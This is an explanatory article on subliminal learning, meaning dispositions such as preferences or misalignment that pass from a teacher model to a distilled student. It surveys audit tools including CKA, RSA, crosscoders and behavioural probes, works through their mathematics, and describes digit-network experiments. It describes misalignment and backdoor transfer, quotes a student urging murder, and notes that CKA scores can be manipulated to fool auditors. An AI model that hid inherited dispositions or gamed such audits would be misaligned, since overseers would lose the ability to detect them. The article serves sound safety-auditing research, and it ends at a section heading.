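# Detecting dispositions that a student model inherits from its teacher: representation comparison and behavioural tests

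## Inherited dispositions and the tools used to look for them

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to obtain smaller and cheaper models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among the recent releases that relied on it. Developers want the student to learn the teacher's skill, but it may also acquire a disposition, meaning a stable tendency in behaviour such as a preference, an attitude to risk or a habit of agreeing with the user. This can happen even when the training data never expresses the disposition, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. An auditor who receives the finished student therefore has reason to check for inherited dispositions. Some methods compare the internal workings of two models,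 while others use only the student's answers.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, named the effect and provided its standard example. They turned an ordinary language model, the base model, into a teacher with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. A filter discarded every completion that broke a strict format, leaving only numbers and punctuation. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining sequences. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small new dataset, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its computations. This copy, the student, never saw the owl prompt. When asked in various wordings to name its favourite animal, it tended to answer with the owl.

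*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A control like this, trained the same way on data from a teacher without the disposition, is called a clean student. Cloud and colleagues also compared their students with the untouched base model.

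Teachers passed on preferences through computer code as well as number sequences. A misaligned teacher, one that gives malicious or dangerous answers, also passed on its misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but the student still became misaligned, while the control students did not. The title of Live Science's article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes one student's reply to a user who had had enough of her husband. Some dispositions did not transfer. Cloud and colleagues gave wealth-seeking as an example in the discussion under their post, and they accept that favourite animals are simple traits from which to generalise.

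For models whose weights are public, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the frozen one (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). The rank is the width of the thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, but at the rank of 8 that Cloud and colleagues chose, LoRA would train only 64,000. LoRA makes experiments with many students affordable, although researchers disagree on whether subliminal learning depends on it.

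Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed traces of the disposition in the data. They prompted language models to act as classifiers, and also showed a model labelled examples in its prompt. Neither method detected the disposition reliably, and the researchers found nothing when they read many examples themselves. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud said that even the model that generated the numbers could not pick out the ones linked to a trait better than chance. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that she still suspected inadequate filtering.

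The best evidence against an overlooked allusion to owls in the sequences came from changing the student. Any capable model should have been able to learn from such an allusion, but a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preference to a student built on GPT-4.1 nano and not to one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that ties the effect to shared starting weights. They concluded that the data contained patterns specific to one model, but that now looks too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer, usually much weaker, between models with different starting weights and even different architectures.

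Tang and colleagues also counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's completions, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three small Pythia models, these sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the original transfer. In four somewhat larger OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%, and in similar earlier experiments on chat models most of the effect disappeared. At least in some models, then, much of the signal is a slight skew in how often each number appears. An inspector could see that skew in a table of frequencies, but could not tell from the table that it had anything to do with owls.

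### Three questions for an audit

If inspecting the data fails, the auditor has to examine the student. The auditor should be clear about the purpose of the audit, because a tool may show that a student changed without showing that the change came from a particular teacher, and neither finding identifies the disposition.

Fine-tuning on any data alters the weights, so a student almost always changes, whether or not it inherits a disposition from its teacher. The size of the change is also a poor guide to inheritance. Tang and colleagues found that longer training on number sequences made their students worse at ordinary language modelling, and that clean students deteriorated to a similar degree without acquiring the teacher's preference.

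Separate provenance methods test whether a change came from a particular teacher. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test in which the auditor trains shadow models to represent the suspect model's possible training histories. Half learn to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning, and half learn from reference answers to the same problems. The auditor then measures the probability each model assigns to the teacher's text and checks which group the suspect model resembles. The two groups separated completely in the study.

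Proof of descent does not amount to proof of inheritance, though. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher with a backdoor, so that it refused 99% of requests containing a secret trigger. A student of the same size, trained on the teacher's number sequences, refused 0.5% of such requests, and one trained on its answers to everyday instructions refused 3%. Both were students of that teacher beyond any doubt, and neither had taken over its habit to any useful degree. (Students that learned from the teacher's full table of next-word probabilities, a richer form of distillation, did take it over in many cases.)

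In most experiments the researchers know what the disposition is because they planted it. An auditor of a released model doesn't know this, and even in the owl experiment it is unclear what the student inherited. A reader who repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano reported under Cloud and colleagues' post that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal 1.05% of the time, against less than 0.0005% for the base model. The student also answered "owl" more often when he asked for any three-letter word. It might have come to like owls, or it might only have become more likely to produce the word "owl". Cloud and colleagues noted in the same discussion that a student trained on owl numbers may also come to like other birds more, so the inherited disposition may not cover exactly the same things as the teacher's.

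### The tools and the access they require

Most of the tools examine the model's internals. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one below, producing a long list of numbers for each token, called its activation. Two models that give the same answer may have quite different activations, so a disposition that is hidden in the answers might show up in the activations.

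Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models that have read the same texts, called the probe inputs. For each model, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the two patterns of similarity agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for this purpose and showed that it can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights.

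Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and rests on the same idea. Researchers compute a table of the distances between all pairs of probe inputs for each model, then correlate the two tables. As *Representational geometry* explains, this means they don't have to match individual units in one system to units in the other.

A crosscoder is a dictionary of recurring patterns, learned from the activations of two models at once. Each entry, or latent, is active on only a few inputs and has one direction for each model. An entry with a strong direction in the student and almost none in the base model may represent something new in the student. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They called their model-comparison results very preliminary and reported many entries that they did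 not understand.

In behavioural probing, the auditor asks the model questions or sets up scenarios and counts how often its answers express the disposition, without examining the model's internals. The results depend on the choice of prompts. Cloud and colleagues had more success eliciting the disposition from Qwen2.5-7B when they put a short list of numbers, like those in the training data, before the question about animals.

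A fifth approach uses the activation shift, which is the student's average activation minus the base model's on the same inputs. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured whether this shift aligns with the trait direction, which is the direction in which the disposition moves the teacher's activations.

The approaches differ a good deal in the access that they demand.

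| Tool | What the auditor must have | What clean students add |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural probing | The student's answers to prompts | How often the same answers occur without the disposition |
| CKA or RSA | Activations of the student and one other model on the same probe inputs | The score that ordinary training produces |
| Crosscoder | Activations of the student and the base model on a large body of text | Which new latents appear after any similar training |
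| Comparison with the trait direction | Activations of the student, the base model and the teacher | How well the directions match without the disposition |

Comparing the student with the base model using CKA or RSA measures how much the student has changed, while comparing it with the teacher measures how similar the two are. The requirements in the last row of the table are the hardest to meet, since an outside auditor will rarely have the teacher's weights and may not know which model the teacher was. If the developer offers a model only as an online service, behavioural probing may be the only option. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, considers another case, in which the auditor has the student and a set of clean students but does not have the teacher or know what the disposition might be.

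### Counting a test's errors

Each of these tools yields a score, and the auditor has to choose the threshold above which to flag a student. Suppose a test gives four students with an inherited disposition scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean students scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The auditor flags every student that scores above 0.5.

Sensitivity is the share of students flagged among those with the disposition, here three out of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share flagged among those without it, here one out of five, or 20%. A stricter threshold of 0.75 would remove the false alarm but lower the sensitivity to 50%.

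AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the test's performance without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen student with the disposition scores higher than a randomly chosen student without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 20 pairs of one student with the disposition and one without. The student with the disposition scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

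The test's practical value depends on how common the disposition is. If 20 students in 1,000 had it, the test with the threshold at 0.5 would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 196 of the other 980. A paper that reports only detections, or only an AUROC, therefore leaves out information an auditor needs.

False-positive rates are also hard to estimate with few models. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), a paper on watermarks that survive distillation, reports no false detections among ten clean teachers or the students distilled from them. Zero false detections in ten teachers is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of up to 25.9%. Madl used 30 clean students to set a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, and got 6.7%. Many experiments on inherited dispositions have fewer controls than either study.

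### Why the control should be a clean student

The base model takes less work to use as a control because it already exists. But a comparison with it mixes the effect of the disposition with the effects of the rest of the training, which can be large enough to reverse a finding.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of Qwen3-32B to be more willing to accept harm to people to achieve an operational goal. They then distilled correct answers to science questions from this version, and separately from the unmodified Qwen3-32B, into smaller models. The test put each model in charge of an operation and measured how often it avoided an action that risked harming someone. Ministral-8B, one of the smaller models, avoided harm in 14.0% of scenarios before distillation. The clean student, taught by the unmodified teacher, did so in 25.1%, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher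 in 18.9%. The latter seems about five points more careful than the base model, but it is about six points less careful than the clean student, as its teacher's disposition would lead one to expect.

Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on test questions, looked for the benefit in its students, and found that comparisons with the base model could err in either direction. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a small Qwen model improved by 3.5 points over the base model after training on that teacher's number sequences. It improved by 2.0 points after training on numbers from a clean teacher, which had never seen the questions, so more than half of the apparent inheritance had nothing to do with them. On ARC-Challenge, another science test, the clean teacher's numbers lowered the score by 2.6 points, so the comparison with the base model understated the transfer. Blank and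 colleagues found a similar effect in activations, where even clean students shifted slightly along the trait direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

The clean student is a better control when its training history closely matches the suspect's. The teacher's history matters too. In an early design by Tang and Yen, training a teacher on material in the same format but unrelated to harm produced 68% of the shift towards accepting harm that they had first seen with the intended material. Tang and colleagues dealt with this problem in some experiments by using a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on synthetic documents like the real teacher's but with no mention of animals.

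Training clean students for comparison takes some extra computing time in a laboratory. An outside auditor would need the base model, the training prompts, the training procedure and a teacher known to be free of the disposition, which is hard to find when nobody knows what the disposition is. The usual substitute is to have the base model generate the clean students' training data. This controls for the effect of training on model-written numbers or answers, but not for whatever else the real teacher learned before it generated its training data.

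## Mathematical analysis: which changes CKA and RSA can register

Clean students show an auditor how a score behaves after ordinary training, but they don't help if the score does not respond to the disposition. For CKA and RSA, the formulas alone show much about whether the score can respond.

### How to compute CKA

The auditor runs n probe inputs through a model and records one activation per input at a chosen layer. For language models this is often the activation at the last token of each text, which *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) used to compare 23 models with one another. Stacking the activations gives a matrix X with one row per probe and one column per unit of the layer. Running the same probes through the other model gives a matrix Y, which may have a different number of columns.

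Linear CKA, the most common version, then takes four steps:

1. **Centering.** Subtract from each column its average over the probes. If each probe is a point in space, this moves the whole cloud of points so that its average lies at the origin.
2. **Gram matrices.** Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of K is the dot product of the first model's activations for probes i and j, which is large when they are long and point the same way.
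3. **Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).** Multiply each entry of K by the entry of L in the same position, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)². The sum is large when pairs of probes that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.
4. **Normalisation.** Divide by the values that the two matrices obtain when each is compared with itself.

In symbols, CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)). Kornblith and colleagues build the centering into the HSIC formula, which gives the same result. They also allow other measures of similarity, called kernels, in place of the dot product. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives more weight to small distances, but it gave similar results to the dot product in most of their experiments.

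CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices when each is written out as a vector.

### How to compute RSA

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed RSA to compare brain recordings with computational models. The method correlates two tables of distances, so its user must choose how to measure distance and how to correlate the tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists Euclidean distance (straight-line distance) and correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units) among the popular measures. For comparing tables, it recommends a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, to avoid assuming that distances in one system are proportional to those in the other. *THINGSvision*, a software package for neural networks,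 also offers cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations.

CKA and RSA come from different research communities, but Williams (2025) proved in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that linear CKA is identical to RSA with squared Euclidean distances if the researcher centers the distance tables and compares them by cosine similarity. Most implementations of RSA skip the centering, so in practice the two give different numbers. An auditor who gets the same verdict from CKA and Euclidean RSA should still not count it as two independent pieces of evidence.

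### What leaves the scores unchanged

Each score is deliberately insensitive to some changes. Rotating the activation space, reordering the units or multiplying all activations by a single number does not affect the pattern of similarity among the probes, so Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index that stays the same under these changes. They wanted the index to change when some directions are stretched more than others. They proved that an index unaffected by such stretching cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many units as probes, provided the probes' activations are linearly independent. Layers of language models commonly have thousands of units, so such an index would need thousands of probes.

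The table compares CKA with two forms of RSA. The comparison assumes that the auditor correlates the distance tables, so multiplying every distance by the same number has no effect.

| Change to the student's activations | CKA | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the space or reorder the units | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all activations by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
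| Multiply each probe's activation by a different positive number | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Add the same vector to every activation | Same | Same | Can change |
| Stretch some directions more than others | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The fourth row matters most for inherited dispositions.

### A shift that all probes share

Suppose a layer has two units and the auditor uses three probes, A, B and C. In the base model, their activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Training shifts each activation by (5, 5), so the student's activations are (6, 5), (5, 6) and (4, 4). This shift is exaggerated for clarity.

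The base model's activations average (0, 0), so centering does not change them. The student's activations average (5, 5), and subtracting that average gives the base model's values. Both models therefore have the same centered Gram matrix, with rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). The squares of its entries sum to 10. Dividing by (3 − 1)² gives 2.5 for all three HSIC values, so CKA is 2.5/2.5 = 1. Without centering, the same calculation would give about 0.02.

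Euclidean distances do not change either, because the probes have all moved together. Cosine distances do change:

| Pair of probes | Euclidean distance, both models | Cosine distance, base model | Cosine distance, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| A and C | 2.24 | 1.71 | 0.004 |
| B and C | 2.24 | 1.71 | 0.004 |

By cosine distance, A and B are the closest pair in the base model and the furthest apart in the student. RSA between the two models gives a correlation of 1 with Euclidean distance and −1 with cosine distance. The results differ because cosine distance depends on the angle between two activations as seen from the origin. The shift moves all three points far to the same side of the origin, where C's direction lies between those of A and B.

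CKA and Euclidean RSA therefore cannot detect a disposition that the student stores as a constant shift, however strong it is. RSA can detect it under some other distances, but even then the shift may be too small to change the result. With a shift of (0.1, 0.1) instead of (5, 5), the cosine distances in the student would be 0.82 for A and B and 1.77 for the other pairs. The order would be the same as in the base model, and the correlation would still be 1. In this example, the order reverses only when the shift exceeds (1, 1), where C passes through the origin.

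Correlation distance falls between the two. *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures* (Walther, 2014) notes that Euclidean distance ignores baseline shifts, while correlation distance ignores differences in scale. Correlation distance also subtracts each activation's average over the units, so it ignores a shift that is equal in every unit, such as (5, 5). A shift that raises some units and lowers others can change it.

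The constant shift matters because much of what a student inherits seems to take this form. Blank and colleagues induced the disposition in the base model by adding a student's average shift to the base model's activations.

Comparing the student with its teacher does not solve the problem. If the teacher and the student each differ from the base model by a constant shift, CKA is 1 for every pair of the three models, even if the two shifts are in opposite directions.

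However, a shift that is constant at one layer may not stay constant at later layers, because they are nonlinear and may respond to the same added vector differently for different texts. CKA could register a trace of the shift at those layers. The size of that trace has to be measured, and the formulas set no lower limit on it.

The auditor can also measure such a shift directly. CKA and RSA are useful for comparing systems whose units do not correspond, but the units of a student fine-tuned from a known base model still correspond to the base model's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses this activation shift, which centering discards.

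### Small changes and rare ones

A disposition may affect some texts more than others. For example, a tendency to agree with the user might alter activations only when the user states an opinion. CKA can register such a change, but only weakly.

Let K be the base model's centered Gram matrix and K + E the student's, where E is the change. Treat both as long lists of numbers again, and suppose that E is at right angles to K and 10% of its length. By Pythagoras, the student's list is √(1 + 0.1²) = √1.01 times as long as the base model's, and the cosine of the angle between them is

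CKA = 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995.

The lowest CKA that any 10% change can produce is √0.99, which also rounds to 0.995. If E pointed along K, it would only rescale the matrix, and CKA would stay at 1. The drop in CKA grows roughly with the square of the change, so a 1% change gives 0.99995 and a 50% change gives about 0.89.

Suppose that an auditor uses 1,000 probes and only 10 of them bring out the disposition. The Gram matrix K has a million entries, of which 19,900 involve at least one of those 10 probes. Assume for simplicity that all entries are about the same size, that the disposition changes only those 19,900 entries, each by 20%, and that the change is at right angles to K. The overall change is 20% of √0.0199, or 2.8%, and CKA is 0.9996.

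A clean student would also score below 1, because ordinary training changes the matrix too. If that change is 10%, the clean student scores 0.9950 and a student that also has the disposition scores about 0.9946. To tell them apart, the auditor would need clean students whose scores vary by much less than 0.0004.

Choosing more relevant probes helps only until they make up half the set. If training moves a fraction p of the probes by the same vector of length c and leaves the rest in place, the average squared displacement after centering is p(1 − p)c². This is about 0.01c² when 10 probes in 1,000 move and reaches its maximum, 0.25c², when half of them do. If every probe brings out the disposition, p is 1 and the displacement after centering is zero, as in the example with three probes. The best set would contain equal numbers of neutral texts and texts that trigger the disposition, but an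 auditor who could assemble it would already have a good idea of what the disposition was.

The scores also depend on the choice of texts and layers, which has nothing to do with dispositions. Potter and colleagues computed CKA with four sets of texts: encyclopedia articles, two kinds of mathematics problem, and questions about common misconceptions. The scores from the encyclopedia articles had relatively low agreement with those from one of the mathematics sets. Their main summary score averages CKA over every pair of layers, one from each model. On that measure Microsoft's phi-4 scores only 0.92 against itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. An auditor looking for differences in the third decimal place should compare each layer only with the same layer of the other model.

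### Outliers and quiet directions

While a widespread change can leave CKA almost untouched, a trivial one can make it collapse. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the probes move by a distance c in one direction and the rest, a fraction ρ of at most one half, stay where they are. They proved that as c grows without limit, linear CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

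ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the stationary probes' average) / (average squared length of all probes) × √D,

where the activations are the original, centered ones and D is an estimate of how many dimensions they effectively occupy. D is usually far smaller than the number of units. The result also covers a single outlier, since centering makes no distinction between one probe moving away from the others and all the others moving away from it. With 10,000 probes, ρ/(1 − ρ) is then about 0.0001, so one probe that moves far enough can pull the score close to zero while the other 9,999 keep their positions.

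Davari and colleagues checked this on an image classifier. They took the activations of 10,000 images at the last layer before the output and moved a subset of them without crossing any class boundary. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to zero, although the same simple classifier could still sort more than 90% of the images correctly from either set. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but the researchers had to move them much farther.

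This weakness could cause false alarms in an audit. A few texts with unusually large activations that happen to shift during fine-tuning might lower a clean student's score more than an inherited disposition lowers another student's. Testing clean students would show whether this happens often with language models. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the transformations that cause the problem.

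Other experiments by Davari and colleagues show that someone could manipulate the score. They trained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, a chart of the similarity between each pair of its layers. They could make all the layers look alike, or all look different, while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point from 85.9%. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. A dishonest developer could presumably use a similar method to give a student whatever score the auditor hoped to see. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with openly released models, because the user may not know how they were trained, and recommend using several similarity measures together. Euclidean RSA would add little as a second measure because of the equivalence with CKA that Williams proved.

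CKA is also insensitive to directions in which the probes vary little. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions from a network's activations hardly changed CKA, even where the deletion made it significantly harder to read useful information from the activations. This happens because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 and a hundred others have a variance of 0.1 each. The hundred small directions together hold half of the total variance, yet deleting all of them gives a CKA of √(100/101), or about 0.995. CKA could therefore miss a disposition that changed how the model uses such directions without adding much variance to them.

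### Too few probes

The calculations so far treat CKA as exact. When the auditor uses few probes and the layer has many units, the standard estimate is too high, and the error can be large. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed CKA between two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got a score of 0.976.

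The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each probe's dot product with itself. In 8,192 dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the dot products between different probes are close to zero relative to those on the diagonal. Both Gram matrices therefore have large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere, and they look alike even though this pattern is all they have in common.

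For random data of this kind, the score is close to d/(d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of probes. With d = 8,192 and n = 200 this gives 0.976, which matches the simulation. The score would still be 0.89 with 1,000 probes and 0.45 with 10,000, so adding probes removes the bias slowly.

A corrected formula works much better. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving matrices K̃ and L̃, and replaces HSIC with

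HSICᵤ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Here 1 stands for a column of ones, so 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all the entries of K̃, and tr(K̃L̃) is the sum of the products of matching entries. The additional terms do the centering. The result is debiased CKA, which lowered the score for the random data from 0.976 to 0.001.

The bias matters for an audit even though a student and its base model are closely related. A large diagonal shared by both models outweighs the entries that describe relations between different probes. A disposition that affects only some texts would appear in those entries, so the bias makes the auditor more likely to miss it. RSA avoids this problem if the auditor correlates only the distances between different probes, which excludes the diagonal.

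Debiasing leaves the other limitations in place. A constant shift still cancels exactly, and a high score is still weak evidence of descent, since Tang, Wu and colleagues found debiased scores of 0.61 to 0.80 between released models with no common origin. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual corrections do not account for a separate bias, which comes from recording only some of a layer's units. Neuroscientists can rarely avoid this bias because they record from a small sample of neurons, but an auditor with full access to a model can avoid it by keeping every unit.

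### The lack of RSA studies

No published study appears to have applied RSA to an inherited disposition, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate for this purpose are unmeasured. Arguments for or against using it depend on calculations like those above.

Two recent papers on subliminal learning study closely related questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) connects hidden transmission with the geometry of representations, but it centres on a matrix of transfer between traits, whereas RSA compares tables of distances between probes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on a teacher's numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, such as an animal or a colour.

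The researchers knew each trait and measured movement towards it, but RSA or CKA might not have flagged the 53 students. If all the images moved towards the trait by about the same amount, centering would remove most of the movement, and Euclidean distances between the images would hardly change.

The image shift was also about the same whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or merely thought about it. But students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. An auditor who found the image shift would learn that the student's training was related to crimson, but would still have to ask the student whether it liked the colour.

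## Experiments in small networks: similarity to the teacher as a sign of transfer

In small networks that classify handwritten digits, CKA between teacher and student rises and falls almost exactly with how much the student inherits. Training these networks takes little compute, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and change one condition at a time. But the networks are very different from a language model with a hidden preference, and the result depends on how the experimenters produced the differences in similarity.

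### A student that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues designed the experiment, and several groups have since repeated it with small variations. In the version by Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, the network takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units and produces 13 numbers. Ten of these are class outputs, one per digit, and the highest gives the network's answer. The other three are auxiliary outputs, which have no assigned meaning. The experiment has five steps:

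1. Draw random starting weights and give the teacher and the student identical copies.
2. Train the teacher on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, correcting only its ten class outputs.
3. Feed the teacher images of random noise and record its three auxiliary outputs.
4. Train the student to reproduce those three numbers on the same noise.
5. Test the student on real digits, using the ten class outputs that it never trained.

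Across 100 repetitions with different random draws, Kitkana and Arora's students averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%.

The skill can transfer this way because the same hidden layers feed all 13 outputs. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, which changes its auxiliary outputs on noise, and the student has to change its own hidden layers to match them. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this on a network with one hidden layer. Their student reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not. When they froze the hidden layer and trained only the weights leading to the auxiliary outputs, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as without any training. Training only the hidden layer gave 73.1%.

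The number of auxiliary outputs limits how much transfers to the student. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply between one and ten outputs, then levelled off, reaching at most about 83%. A student with access to a language model's full table of probabilities can learn from tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same weights its teacher started from and takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, its weights move either towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction. This holds whatever the inputs are.

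Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the reasoning. Let Δ be the teacher's displacement, meaning its trained weights minus the starting weights. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. Gradient descent on the squared difference then moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

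Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is a sum of squares and therefore never negative.

Consider a network with two weights and one auxiliary output, which rises by 1 for each unit added to the first weight and by 2 for each unit added to the second. If training moves the teacher's weights by (3, −1), its auxiliary output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. Training the student to match that output moves the student's weights in the direction (1, 2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but a small step still brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's overall, because the dot product of (1, 2) with the teacher's displacement is positive (3 − 2 = 1). If the teacher's weights had instead moved by (2, −1), its output would not have changed, and the student would have had nothing to learn from.

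Moving towards the teacher makes the student better at recognising digits, at least when the teacher has taken only one small step. That step followed the direction that most reduced the teacher's errors, so any small movement with a positive component along it also reduces them. If the two models start from different weights, they no longer share the same J, so the dot product is no longer a sum of squares and can have either sign.

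The theorem covers one training step, but the students in Kitkana and Arora's experiment took about 300. At each step, the researchers compared the student's update with the update that would have most improved its digit classification. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the component of each update that helped classification, the students finished at 10.1% accuracy, about chance for ten digits, so that small component accounted for essentially the whole skill. These students still matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs as well as the others did. We therefore can't tell what else a student has inherited from how well it imitates its teacher on the training data.

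Transfer may not require shared starting weights. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Through Noise* that a student can learn digits this way without closely matched starting weights if its output layer is compatible with the teacher's.

### Breaking the transfer

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, asked whether the transfer succeeds because the auxiliary outputs contain enough information about the digits or because shared weights allow the student's hidden layers to align with the teacher's. Their network had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the student reached 54.3% under the standard settings.

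They first varied the teacher's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps. A higher rate moves the teacher further from the shared starting weights. The table shows results for six of the nine rates, each averaged over five random draws of starting weights.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
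| 0.0003 | 94.3% | 54.3% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At a rate of 0.01 the teacher classified digits as well as at 0.0003, but the student learned nothing. The auxiliary outputs still carried about 1.79 bits of information about the digit, against 1.84 bits at 0.0003, so a lack of information cannot explain the failure. Zhang and Chen found the same rise and fall in their own networks. They attribute the fall to the approximation behind the theorem, because once the teacher has moved far enough, JΔ no longer describes the change in its outputs, and many different changes to the student's weights can reproduce those outputs.

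Freezing layers showed that the student learns more in its first layer than in its output layer. With every layer free to change, students in this experiment averaged 42.3% accuracy. Freezing the weights between the image and the first hidden layer cut that to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer cut it only to 38.2%. The output layer still has to be shared with the teacher, though. In a separate set of runs that started from 64.3%, drawing new random weights for the whole output layer reduced accuracy to 9.3%, and redrawing only the part that produces the auxiliary outputs reduced it to 38.0%. This agrees with Brockers and colleagues' emphasis on compatible output layers.

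Chauhan and Shah also trained students on the averaged auxiliary outputs of several teachers, where each added teacher had its own starting weights. Accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two, 24.3% with three and 19.8% with five. The averaged outputs of five teachers carried as much information about the digits as one teacher's outputs, but the student could no longer use it.

The large effects in these experiments are convincing, but the exact percentages are less so. The unmodified student averaged 42.3%, 54.3% or 64.3% depending on the experiment, and Chauhan and Shah attribute the differences to different random draws. The 22-point gap between the lowest and highest averages is surprisingly large, given that each is an average of five students whose results varied by only about 4 to 6 points.

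### How far CKA tracked the transfer

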